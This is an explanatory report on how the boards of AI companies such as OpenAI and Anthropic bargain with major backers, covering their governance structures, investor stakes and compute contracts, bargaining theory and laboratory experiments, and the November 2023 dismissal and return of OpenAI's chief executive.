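# How the Boards of AI Companies Bargain with Major Investors and Backers

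## Who governs an AI company and who pays for it

The companies that build the most capable AI systems need enormous amounts of money and computing power, and they get much of both from a handful of larger technology companies. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia each own part of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. These larger companies, and others such as the Japanese investment group SoftBank, are *backers*, meaning organisations that supply an AI company with money, computing power or access to customers, whether or not they own shares. Several also sell their own AI models.

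OpenAI and Anthropic each profess a public mission, and each has a body that guards this mission and has the power to appoint most or all of the company's directors. The backers have no such power. Such a board has *formal authority*, the legal right to make decisions. It is less clear whether it also has *real authority*, the practical ability to make decisions and have them carried out, because other organisations control resources the company needs to survive. What a board can do when a backer objects became a practical question in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days after Microsoft had offered jobs to him and his staff.

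### What a board does and to whom it answers

A board of directors has final legal authority over a corporation. It hires and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest transactions, such as a merger, a sale of the company or an issue of new shares. The chief executive runs the business from day to day and hires everyone else. A *control right* is a legal power to decide or block something, such as the election of directors or a sale of the company.

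Directors owe fiduciary duties, which require them to take reasonable care over decisions and to put the interests they serve ahead of their own. In an ordinary company, they owe these duties to the corporation and its shareholders. Anthropic, explaining its own structure in 2023, noted that many parts of corporate law also encourage directors to serve shareholders. Shareholders elect directors and can remove them, only shareholders can sue them, and directors often take part of their pay in stock.

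Most backers are ordinary companies in this sense. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued over its alleged betrayal of its founding purpose, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in the case in May 2026. According to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026), Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told reporters afterwards that Nadella had confirmed a duty to maximise profit for Microsoft. Toberoff meant this as an accusation, but it is roughly what the law expects of the head of an ordinary company. Bargaining is difficult because the AI company directors these backers negotiate with may owe their duties to something other than profit.

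A *public benefit corporation* is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. The status protects directors who turn down a profitable deal on public grounds, but does not require them to do so. It also gives the public no right to elect or sue directors, which Anthropic gave as its reason for wanting more than the legal form.

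A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to its stated purpose, and in the United States the state attorney general, rather than investors, enforces those duties. OpenAI therefore spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it reorganised in 2025. Directors must protect the nonprofit's money as well as its mission. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk's side, argued that a nonprofit with for-profit partners must not let the value it creates enrich them while leaving the nonprofit short of funds.

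### OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since October 2025 the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation, and the subsidiary has been a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation alone has the right to appoint every member of the Group's board and to replace directors at any time. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's first restructuring plan, says that only the right to appoint is exclusive. Someone else may therefore be able to remove a director, though only the Foundation can name the replacement. The coalition also says that OpenAI needs the Foundation's approval for decisions on safety and security, and that the Foundation can stop it from releasing a model.

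The OpenAI Foundation formally supervises its subsidiary, OpenAI Group, but nearly the same people sit on both boards. Under the 2025 arrangement, every Foundation director also joined the Group's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee and attends Group meetings as a non-voting observer. OpenAI promised to move a second director into the same position within a year. In 2026, the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, would join its board and, like Kolter, be a non-voting observer at the Group.

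OpenAI defends the overlap between its nonprofit and for-profit boards as a way to avoid fragmented governance. Toberoff asked whether the nonprofit controls the for-profit or the reverse. He was arguing for a client, but the concern has some basis, because a director who has just approved a financing for the Group may then have to judge it on behalf of the mission, alongside colleagues who mostly approved it too.

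Anthropic has no nonprofit parent. Its equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has places for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that pays nothing but elects a majority of the directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that this meant four of the seven directors at the time of the listing. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, and Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a majority of that vote. The trustees appoint their own successors. Christiano was one of the first five trustees.

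In 2023 Anthropic said it did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy, but to attend to long-range matters, such as whether the company's leaders have an incentive to test models for catastrophic risks rather than rush them to market. It also called the trust an experiment and let large supermajorities of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run the company and, together with the employees, can overrule the trust.

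### What backers supply and what they can hold back

In *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026), OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment and said it needed "compute, distribution, and capital" to grow, where "compute" means computing power. The announcement covered all three, since Amazon and Nvidia were investing money and supplying computing capacity in the same set of deals. As in this case, one backer often holds several kinds of contract with the same AI company, and each kind gives the backer something different to withhold.

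The simplest way to back an AI company is to buy **shares**. The buyer gets a claim on future profits and sometimes a vote. It cannot take back money it has already paid, so its leverage lies in the next payment. For this reason investors often promise a large sum and pay it in *tranches*, parts that fall due only when the company meets a stated condition. Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion in February 2026, paid $15 billion, and tied the other $35 billion to a stock market listing or a major technical breakthrough. OpenAI had achieved neither when Amazon paid the rest at the end of July, according to *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%* (Zhang, 2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI had renegotiated its cloud contract with Microsoft, which had hindered Amazon's own cloud business with OpenAI. The renegotiation, rather than either written milestone,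 seems to have been the deciding condition.

**Convertible notes** are loans that the lender can later exchange for shares. The lender ranks ahead of shareholders if the company fails and shares in the gains if it succeeds. It may also have some choice over how large its stake becomes. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, calls Amazon's notes in Anthropic "seemingly endless". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, reports that the notes convert only while Amazon's stake is at or below 12% of the company, and that Amazon chose not to waive that cap for the listing. If all the notes converted, Amazon would own 23.6%.

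**Cloud credits** are prepaid rights to use a provider's data centres. A backer that invests credits spends less cash and keeps its own servers in use, and the AI company cannot spend the credits anywhere else. Siegler similarly describes Microsoft's original arrangement with OpenAI as compute traded for a share of profits. The provider can withhold further capacity, and a developer halfway through training a large model cannot easily move the work to another cloud.

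In a **compute commitment**, an AI company contracts with a backer to buy or rent a stated amount of computing capacity over several years. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Lichtenberg puts the two companies' combined investment in Anthropic at roughly $51 billion, so Anthropic has promised them more than four times what they have invested. The suppliers get predictable revenue and Anthropic gets a claim on scarce machines, though Anthropic warned investors that cloud providers may prioritize their own needs or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested".

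**Distribution** is access to customers. Many businesses buy AI models through their existing cloud accounts, and the cloud provider keeps a fee. Such sales brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and, Lichtenberg reports, about 44% between January and September 2026. The providers also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, while Google and Amazon sell their own models, Gemini and Nova, to similar customers. A provider could steer buyers towards its own model or stop offering Claude. Anthropic has some protection because it sells through several providers. In May 2026 it described Claude as the first leading model available on all three of the largest clouds. Amazon remained its primary cloud provider.

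### Who held what in late 2026

Ownership figures for AI companies go out of date quickly because each funding round creates new shares and shrinks existing shareholders' percentages. Most accounts still give OpenAI's October 2025 split of 26% for the Foundation, 27% for Microsoft and 47% for employees and other investors. In its annual report, Microsoft put its stake at about 25% as of 30 June 2026, counting convertible securities as if they had already become shares.

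The Foundation's current stake in OpenAI has to be estimated. Investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the 2026 round and at about $852 billion after it. If the new shares diluted all older holdings equally, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22%. Testimony in May 2026 valued the stake at nearly $200 billion, which would be about 23%, and a fall in line with Microsoft's would leave 24%. The stake could rise again because the Foundation also owns a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if OpenAI's share price grows more than tenfold over fifteen years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that those rights were worth $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, on top of $140.2 billion in equity.

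Amazon owns roughly 5% of OpenAI, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which relies on the *Financial Times*. The figures for SoftBank and Nvidia are much less reliable. They come from an unofficial web page, *Leaked Cap Table* (2026), and the Nvidia figure may have been calculated rather than leaked, since it exactly equals the company's announced $30 billion investment divided by an $852 billion valuation.

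Anthropic's figures are firmer because they come from its final prospectus of November 2026. They count shares outstanding after the listing but before the underwriters' option to buy extra shares, which reduces both stakes slightly. Fortune (2026) reported from court documents that Google's stake was roughly 14% in June. At the listing, Google bought about $10 billion of a $26 billion private sale of shares. Six other technology companies bought the rest, which together gave them about 1.5% of Anthropic.

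| Company | Holder | Stake | Date of figure | Votes | Directors it can appoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | 26%; since then probably 22–24% | October 2025; estimate for late 2026 | Sole right to appoint directors | All |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | About 25% (27% in October 2025) | June 2026 | None on appointing directors | None |
| OpenAI | SoftBank | About 12% (unofficial) | April 2026 | None on appointing directors | None |
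| OpenAI | Amazon | About 5% | July 2026 | None on appointing directors | None |
| OpenAI | Nvidia | About 3.5% (unofficial) | April 2026 | None on appointing directors | None |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | No economic stake | November 2026 | Special stock that elects directors | Four of seven |
| Anthropic | Amazon | 14.6% | November 2026 | None on general matters | None |
| Anthropic | Google | 13.4% | November 2026 | None on general matters | None |
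| Anthropic | Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC | About 1.5% together, plus any earlier holdings | November 2026 | None on general matters with the shares they bought at the listing | None |

No backer in the table can appoint a director at either company. Siegler thinks the backers stop short of control only because control "would actually raise red flags". That is a guess about motive, but it fits the pattern of very large stakes, no board seats, and commercial contracts that give the backers rights their shares do not. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each own part of both companies, so any of them that fell out with one would still have a stake in the other.

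Backers would still damage their own accounts if they cut off an AI company. Microsoft had paid in $11.9 billion of its $13 billion commitment to OpenAI by June 2026, and in the preceding twelve months it recorded about twice as much, $24.1 billion, in revenue from OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports from the company's accounts that this revenue reached $10 billion in the following quarter, some 11% of Microsoft's total revenue and more than it made from Xbox. Microsoft has to build and power the data centres that earn this revenue, so not all of it is profit, but leaving them idle would be expensive if OpenAI stopped paying for them. Amazon recorded gains of $62.9 billion on its private holdings between January and September 2026, and most of that came from Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg. The AI companies' directors know what their backers could lose, but how far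 this helps them depends on which side could hold out longer in a dispute.

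## What bargaining theory and experiments predict

Economists usually analyse a negotiation by working out what each side would have without a deal. A party's *disagreement payoff* is what it gets while talks continue without an agreement. For example, an AI company in a dispute with a backer may still use computing capacity under older contracts and earn revenue. A party's *outside option* is what it gets by leaving the talks for good and dealing with someone else. Both can strengthen a negotiator, but in different ways, so a board that confuses them can badly misjudge what a second supplier is worth to it, or how much to fear a backer's offer to hire its staff.

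### Dividing what a deal adds

The mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), asked how two rational and equally skilled people would divide the gains from cooperating. He required the division to waste nothing and to treat people in identical positions identically. It also had to stay the same if someone measured the payoffs in different units, or if options that nobody would have chosen disappeared. Only one division meets all these conditions, and it is the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement payoffs. If the parties can divide the value of a deal freely and are indifferent to risk, each side gets:

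its own disagreement payoff + ½ × (value of the deal − both disagreement payoffs)

Suppose a deal between a board and a backer is worth 100 in total, in arbitrary units that for the board include progress on the mission as well as money. Without a deal, the board would have 30 and the backer 10, so a deal adds 60. Each side gets half of the 60 on top of what it would have had anyway, which leaves the board with 60 and the backer with 40. Each gains 30, and the product of the gains is 900. With a 70/30 split, the gains would be 40 and 20, and their product only 800.

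Suppose the backer can hire the company's staff. If talks fail, the board will have only 5 and the backer will have 50. A deal now adds 45, and the split becomes 27.5 for the board and 72.5 for the backer. The board has lost more than half its share, even though the backer has not hired anyone and the deal is worth as much as before. If a second supplier then raises what the board would have without a deal from 5 to 35, the split becomes 42.5 for the board and 57.5 for the backer. The board gains 15 even if it never buys anything from the second supplier.

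Nash's formula leaves out the bargaining process, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein modeled in 1982 as two parties taking turns making offers, with each losing something by waiting. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys this model and its successors. When offers can be exchanged quickly, two equally patient parties split the value about evenly. If one party is more patient, it gets more, in proportion to how much more slowly a deal loses value for it. For example, if a deal loses 3% of its value each month for the board and 1% for the backer, and neither earns anything while they bargain, the board gets a quarter of the total.

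Small changes to these assumptions can greatly change the result. If each side loses a fixed sum per round of talks instead of a percentage, the side that loses less gets everything or nearly everything, however small the difference. The exact shares predicted therefore deserve little trust, but the prediction that the side that loses less by waiting does better is more dependable. For wage talks during a strike, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein recommend using what the workers and the employer each receive while the strike lasts. In a dispute between an AI company and its backer, the equivalent figures are the company's cash and the capacity it can still use, and the revenue the backer loses while its data centres stand idle.

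### When an alternative elsewhere matters

The example above used Nash's formula in a common but questionable way. It counted the value of hiring the staff as the backer's disagreement payoff, although the backer can collect that value only by giving up on a deal. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) distinguishes two pressures to settle, the dislike of waiting and the fear that something will end the talks. Unlike these pressures, an option that a party can take only by leaving the talks has no effect unless it is better than what the party would get by staying, and then it only sets a minimum for that party's payoff.

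If a backer expects 40 from the board and could get 30 elsewhere, its threat to leave is not credible, because leaving would make it worse off. If it could get 50 elsewhere, the board has to offer 50 to keep it, but no more, since at 50 the backer no longer gains by leaving.

Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, uses a house sale to illustrate the difference between a disagreement payoff and an outside option. The owner can live in the house while she negotiates with one buyer, so the benefit of living there is part of her disagreement payoff. A second buyer's offer is an outside option because she cannot accept it without ending talks with the first.

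Wickelgren also shows how much this can change a settlement, using a simplified version of an American mining case. A mining company has promised to restore a farmer's topsoil. The work would cost the company $30,000 and is worth $8,000 to the farmer, so both can gain if the company pays him to drop the demand. Under Nash's formula he gets $19,000, which is his $8,000 plus half of the $22,000 difference. But once the soil is restored, the farmer has something worth $8,000 and nothing left to sell, so the company can offer him $8,000 and wait. With an order to keep buying coal every month, the seller earns money while the two sides talk. A computing contract that stays in force during a dispute resembles the coal order.

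| Situation | Nash's formula, counting the value of leaving (board/backer) | Outside option rule (board/backer) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side has an alternative partner | 60/40 | 60/40 |
| The backer can hire the staff and get 50 | 27.5/72.5 | 50/50 |
| The board can also turn to a second supplier and get 35 | 42.5/57.5 | 50/50 |

Under the outside option rule, the job offer reduces what the board gets by 10 rather than 32.5, and the second supplier's offer doesn't help the board because it already gets more than 35. As long as the backer can get 50 by leaving, the board gains more by making the staff harder to hire than by finding another supplier.

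Which column is more accurate depends on how the talks would end. If they end only when the backer chooses to break them off, the outside option rule applies. If staff might resign at any moment, the talks could collapse for reasons neither side controls. In Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein's analysis, the payoffs after a collapse then go back into Nash's formula, and the split approaches 27.5/72.5 when this risk matters much more than the loss from waiting. A job offer can also hurt the board before anyone leaves. If staff stay but stop working, the board's payoff during the talks falls, say from 30 to 5, while the backer's stays at 10, and the split becomes 47.5/52.5.

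The outside option rule also assumes that a party hears one more offer before it leaves, so the other side always has a chance to save the deal. If a party can instead make a final offer and leave as soon as the other refuses, several outcomes are consistent with rational behaviour, including some in which both sides believe the ultimatum and some in which they do not. Short deadlines therefore favour whichever side can convince the other that its offer is final.

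### How people bargain in the laboratory

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested the two rules against each other. Pairs of London School of Economics students who had not studied bargaining theory took turns proposing how to divide £7, which shrank by a tenth after each refusal. The second player could leave and take a fixed sum of £0, £2 or £4, depending on the group.

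The two rules make different predictions when the second player's option is worth £2 or £4. If the option counts as a disagreement payoff, that player should get about £4.50 with a £2 option and £5.50 with a £4 option, ignoring the small advantage of moving first. Under the outside option rule, a £2 option should change nothing, because half of £7 is already more than £2, and a £4 option should raise the player's share only to £4. The students' behavior fit the outside option rule much better. Agreements clustered near an equal split when the option was worth nothing or £2, and nearer to £4 when it was worth £4.

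The students may have reached these agreements without reasoning strategically. People who like equal splits, and depart from them only when the other person would otherwise leave, would reach the same ones. Wickelgren notes that the outside option rule generally gives more equal divisions than Nash's formula when both parties stand to gain, so a taste for fairness is no reason to prefer the formula. Under either explanation, a board gets little leverage from an alternative that is worse than its current deal.

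Other experiments are less favourable to the theory. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied the cost of delay, the outside options, the chance that talks would end, and who moved first. The results largely refuted the theory's predictions, and many outcomes wasted value. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players who had one seemed to expect this. Still, behaviour tended to differ more between conditions where the theory predicted larger differences.

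People also hold back when they have a strong bargaining position. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had subjects earn their disagreement payoffs rather than be given them, which should make people feel more entitled to use them. In about a quarter of cases, one person's disagreement payoff was more than half of the total, so an equal split would have left that person worse off than no deal. Subjects still responded less to their bargaining position than theory predicts. Chang and Kim gave buyers an outside option and found no significant change in what buyers or sellers earned. Some buyers turned down an offer because they were optimistic that the next one would be better.

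Agreements that no court will enforce also matter to boards, since a backer may promise support without putting it in a contract. In *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2015) assumed that people are honest but find it hard to resist temptation. They compared four models of what such people would agree to, two based on splitting the difference and two on the outside option rule. One of the outside option models clearly predicted behaviour best.

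Zwick and Mak review experiments with alternating offers and find that behaviour often departs from theory but sometimes comes close to it. The experiments favour the outside option rule over a mechanical use of Nash's formula, but they also suggest that real terms will shift less than either calculation implies. Smaller shifts would help a weak board, but only if executives at a large technology company feel the same pull towards an even split as students do, and no experiment described here tests that.

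### Why contracts leave room for pressure

A board cannot avoid later bargaining by settling everything in the first contract. Nobody can list every event that might matter over a ten-year computing contract in a field that changes each month. Some foreseeable events are hard to define, such as a model being too dangerous to release. And a contract term is of little use if a judge could not tell whether the event it covers had happened. Economists call contracts with these gaps incomplete.

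Incomplete contracts lead to *hold-up*, in which one side demands better terms after the other has made an investment it cannot easily redirect. Suppose an AI company could spend 30 on adapting its software to one supplier's chips, and this would make their cooperation worth 50 more, for a net gain of 20. The adapted software is useless on other chips, so the investment does not improve what the company would get without a deal. When the two renegotiate, the supplier gets half of the extra 50 under Nash's formula. The company gets only 25 in return for the 30 it spent, so it will not invest if it foresees this.

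Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that ownership matters because the owner of an asset decides how to use it in every situation that the contract does not cover. This makes it harder for the other party to demand better terms after the owner has invested, so the owner is more willing to invest. The other party becomes more exposed to such demands and less willing to invest. Grossman and Hart concluded that the party whose investment matters most should own the asset. Hart and John Moore extended the argument in 1990 to employees, who are more productive with some assets than without them. An AI researcher, for example, needs a great deal of computing power, which a backer that owns data centres can offer along with a salary and an ordinary employer cannot.

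Hold-up threatens backers too. A cloud provider that builds a data centre for one customer cannot easily redirect that investment, so the customer could later demand a lower price. Fixed compute commitments like Anthropic's protect the supplier from this. They also make delay expensive for the AI company, which must keep paying while it negotiates.

Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton asked in 1992 who should hold control when a founder and an investor want different things. In their model, the founder cares about money but also about something the investor cannot share, such as reputation or the satisfaction of building a particular product, and has no spare cash to compensate the investor for an unprofitable choice. The founder should have control if pursuing those private interests creates the most total value, and the investor should have it if pursuing financial return does. If neither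 reliably does, it can be best for the founder to have control while results are good and for the investor to take over when they are bad. An ordinary loan works this way, because the lender gains power over the company only when the company fails to pay.

A board's mission resembles the founder's private interest in that investors cannot collect it as a return. But Aghion and Bolton counted only the founder's and the investor's gains, while a board with a public mission is supposed to consider people outside the company. Transferring control to investors in bad times may suit both parties to a contract and still harm everyone else, especially if a company short of cash is also tempted to cut its safety testing.

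### Who can get a decision carried out

Bargaining matters only if a board cannot simply decide and have others obey. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain why the person with the legal right to decide often does not make the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to learn which project is best. The superior chooses the project if she finds out, and otherwise accepts the subordinate's recommendation, as long as their interests are close enough that this is better than doing nothing.

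Suppose directors inform themselves properly about 20% of the decisions that reach them, and managers about 80%, independently of each other. The board has formal authority over all these decisions but real authority over only 20% of them. In another 64% it approves what the managers recommend, and in the remaining 16% nobody knows enough to act. Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that increase subordinates' real authority, including overloaded superiors, lenient rules, urgent decisions and a subordinate with a good reputation. Most of these are likely to hold when part-time directors oversee a famous chief executive in a fast-moving industry. A board can correct some of this by hiring its own experts, but the model also gives it a reason not to intervene too much, because managers who are often overruled have less incentive to look for good projects.

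Aghion and Tirole focus on knowledge, but a well-informed board can still fail if people refuse to carry out its decision, and the law gives it little help in making its own staff comply. Bolton, Wang and Yang (2014), in *A Theory of Liquidity and Risk Management*, start from the fact that nobody can legally bind themselves to a firm for life in return for finance. Hart and Moore (1991) had already worked out what this means for lenders in *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital*, published as a journal article in 1994. "Inalienability" here means that people cannot sell or pledge their future work as they could a building.

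In Hart and Moore's model, an entrepreneur borrows money for a project that needs her skills. If the project will earn 100 with her and 40 without her, and she owes 90, she can threaten to quit unless the lender accepts less, because the lender cannot seize her skills. A lender who understands this will not let her debt grow that large, so the possibility that she will quit limits how much she can owe at any time. Assets that last, and that other people can use, raise the limit.

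The same reasoning applies to both the board and the backers of an AI company. Neither can own the researchers, and the company's value may depend more on them than on its buildings or even its existing models. But a backer that also employs AI researchers can hire the people who leave, which Hart and Moore's lender cannot do. A departure that would ruin an ordinary investor may therefore leave this backer with most of what it wanted.

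Sociologists reached similar conclusions. Emerson, in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), defined one party's power over another as the other's dependence on it. A party is more dependent the more it wants what the other controls, and less dependent the more easily it can get it elsewhere. The weaker party can therefore reduce the imbalance by wanting the thing less, finding other sources, combining with others in the same position, or giving the stronger party something that makes the relationship more valuable to it. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied this idea to organisations in 1978, arguing that an outside group has more power over an organisation when it controls a resource the organisation needs, can decide how to allocate it, and has few rival suppliers. By this reasoning, computing capacity should usually give a backer more power than money does, because a company can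 replace an investor more easily than a large data centre that is already running its models.

Dependence theory covers cases that bargaining models mostly leave out, in which a board drops a proposal because it expects a backer to object, and no offer, threat or negotiation takes place. Including these cases makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because outsiders cannot distinguish a board that gave way in advance from one that agreed all along. The theory is most useful when researchers specify in advance which resource matters, so that later events can prove it wrong.

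### When staff threaten to leave together

A board can usually survive losing one researcher, but perhaps not most of them. Employees deciding whether to leave face what economists call a coordination problem, in which each person's choice depends on what colleagues do, because a company that has lost its staff is a poor place to work.

Suppose that staying is worth 100 to an employee if everyone else stays, and that this value falls steadily to zero as more people leave. An employee who has to find a new job alone can expect one worth 40, so leaving makes sense only if more than 60% of colleagues go. If a backer then offers every employee a job worth 70, with the same team and similar pay, leaving makes sense once more than 30% go. Even before anyone accepts it, the offer halves the number of departures needed to start a general walkout.

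In both cases there are two stable outcomes: everyone stays or everyone leaves. Which one happens depends on what employees expect of each other. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, who studied similar problems in currency crises, showed that a little private uncertainty about the payoffs can narrow the prediction to one outcome. In a simple case like this one, a wavering employee does best to act as if every possible share of departures, from none to all, were equally likely. Staying is then worth 50 on average, which is more than finding a job alone (40) but less than accepting the backer's offer (70). The offer therefore changes the prediction from everyone staying to everyone leaving.

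Real employees differ in how many colleagues they would need to see leave first. To show how much such differences can matter, Mark Granovetter in 1978 imagined 100 people deciding whether to join a riot. One will act alone, one needs to see one other person act, one needs to see two, and so on up to 99. All 100 join. But if the person who needed to see one other act now needs to see two, only the first person riots. Because almost identical groups can behave very differently, a board that knows its employees' average opinion may still be unable to predict a walkout.

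A public letter helps employees coordinate a departure because they can see how many colleagues have signed before anyone resigns. Signing is a much smaller step than resigning, so the number of signatures probably overstates how many would leave. This may not matter much to the negotiation, because if the board and the backer both think a mass departure is likely, the risk already affects what each expects without a deal. Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff in November 2023 gave them another place to work in the middle of a dispute. A board can reduce the risk of departures by making it more attractive to stay, for instance by appointing a credible interim leader or explaining its decision clearly, and by acting before employees come to expect that everyone else will leave.

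### Predictions for the boards of AI companies

Nobody has measured the payoffs used in these examples, and a board in a dispute would not know them. Laboratory subjects know how much money they are dividing and keep what they win, whereas directors must guess how badly a backer needs a deal and bargain on behalf of others. Directors' legal duties may also forbid a trade that a laboratory subject would happily make. Some of what they bargain over, such as whether to release a model, is hard to divide.

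The number of parties adds another difficulty. Rubinstein's model gives one definite answer for two bargainers. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a version with three, in which everyone must consent. If the players are patient enough, any division at all can be the outcome. A board, a backer and a staff able to act together are three parties, and several backers with stakes in more than one AI company make the situation more complicated still. Models like these can suggest which way a change will push the result, but they cannot say how far. Five predictions are specific enough to check against what has happened at AI companies and in other industries:

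1. Boards will concede more when cash or computing capacity is about to run out than when existing contracts keep both flowing. If companies with plenty of both concede just as much, the ability to wait is less important than the models assume.
2. A second supplier will improve a board's terms if it can serve the company while a dispute continues, or if its offer is better than the current deal. A supplier that could replace the first only after several years should make little difference.
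3. Formal rights will work best where refusing is enough, as when a board blocks a sale. They will work worst where staff or a backer must cooperate, as when a board replaces a chief executive whom employees want to follow.
4. A job offer open to the whole staff will affect a dispute even if nobody takes it up. The effect should be larger if the offer also makes up for the shares employees would lose by leaving and gives them enough computing power to continue their work.
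5. When contracts come up for renegotiation, the side that has invested more in things it cannot use elsewhere will give more ground, unless fixed payments or control rights protect it. This could be the backer as easily as the AI company.

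## The removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Tuesday night the directors had agreed to take him back, and most of them had agreed to leave the board. The dispute is unusually well documented because Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft brought out private messages from those days and sworn testimony from most of the people involved.

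### The board's powers and its reasons

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members at the time. Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three directors were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever and the three outsiders formed a majority and voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. Schizer, Musk's expert witness on nonprofits, told the jury that directors may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing a nonprofit's mission, the Californian news site Piedmont Exedra reported.

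Microsoft had no seat on the board and no vote. Its contract let it block certain major decisions. Citing an internal OpenAI memo, the technology news site GeekWire lists changes of structure, payments to partners, mergers and dissolution as examples, but not the choice of chief executive.

Toner testified that the board acted because Altman lacked honesty and candour and resisted oversight. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, published extracts from McCauley's deposition, in which she agreed that six incidents had contributed to the decision. Altman had released ChatGPT without telling the board beforehand, and she and Toner learned of it from screenshots on social media. He had said that a safety panel had approved three additions to GPT-4, and that OpenAI's lawyers thought a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the panel's review. The directors stopped believing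 either statement. He had not disclosed a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the panel's review. According to McCauley, he had also falsely claimed that she wanted Toner off the board, and had delayed the appointment of an AI safety expert as a director.

OpenAI and Microsoft ran the safety panel together, and Toner testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the panel's approval. One of the board's grievances therefore concerned the conduct of OpenAI's largest backer as well as Altman's. In the argument over new directors, the board had considered several AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, while Altman generally proposed people from commercial start-ups.

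Altman has defended himself on some of these points. He called ChatGPT a research preview of existing technology and said the board had been talking about a chat product for months. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered "I believe so".

Much of the board's evidence came from a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote at the outside directors' request. He sent it only to them because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he knew about them. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until departures left a board whose majority was not obviously friendly to Altman. He admitted that he had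 not checked Murati's information with the other people it concerned.

### From Friday to Tuesday

The four directors signed the decision on Thursday 16 November and told Murati that night that she would be interim chief executive. On Friday she called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Nadella thought a director should have contacted him beforehand, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and partner, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

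At noon Pacific time the directors told Altman by video call that he was fired, and they published a short statement saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman from the board. He resigned from the company within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's head of research, and a handful of other researchers. Scott wrote in an email that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

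On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". By the evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., with RAI short for "responsible artificial intelligence". Nadella forwarded Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, saying the company could fund the subsidiary and support Altman however he needed. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, which would cover their pay and the shares they stood to lose.

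Sutskever testified that the directors also held a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He was very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were more receptive, and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. The discussion ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

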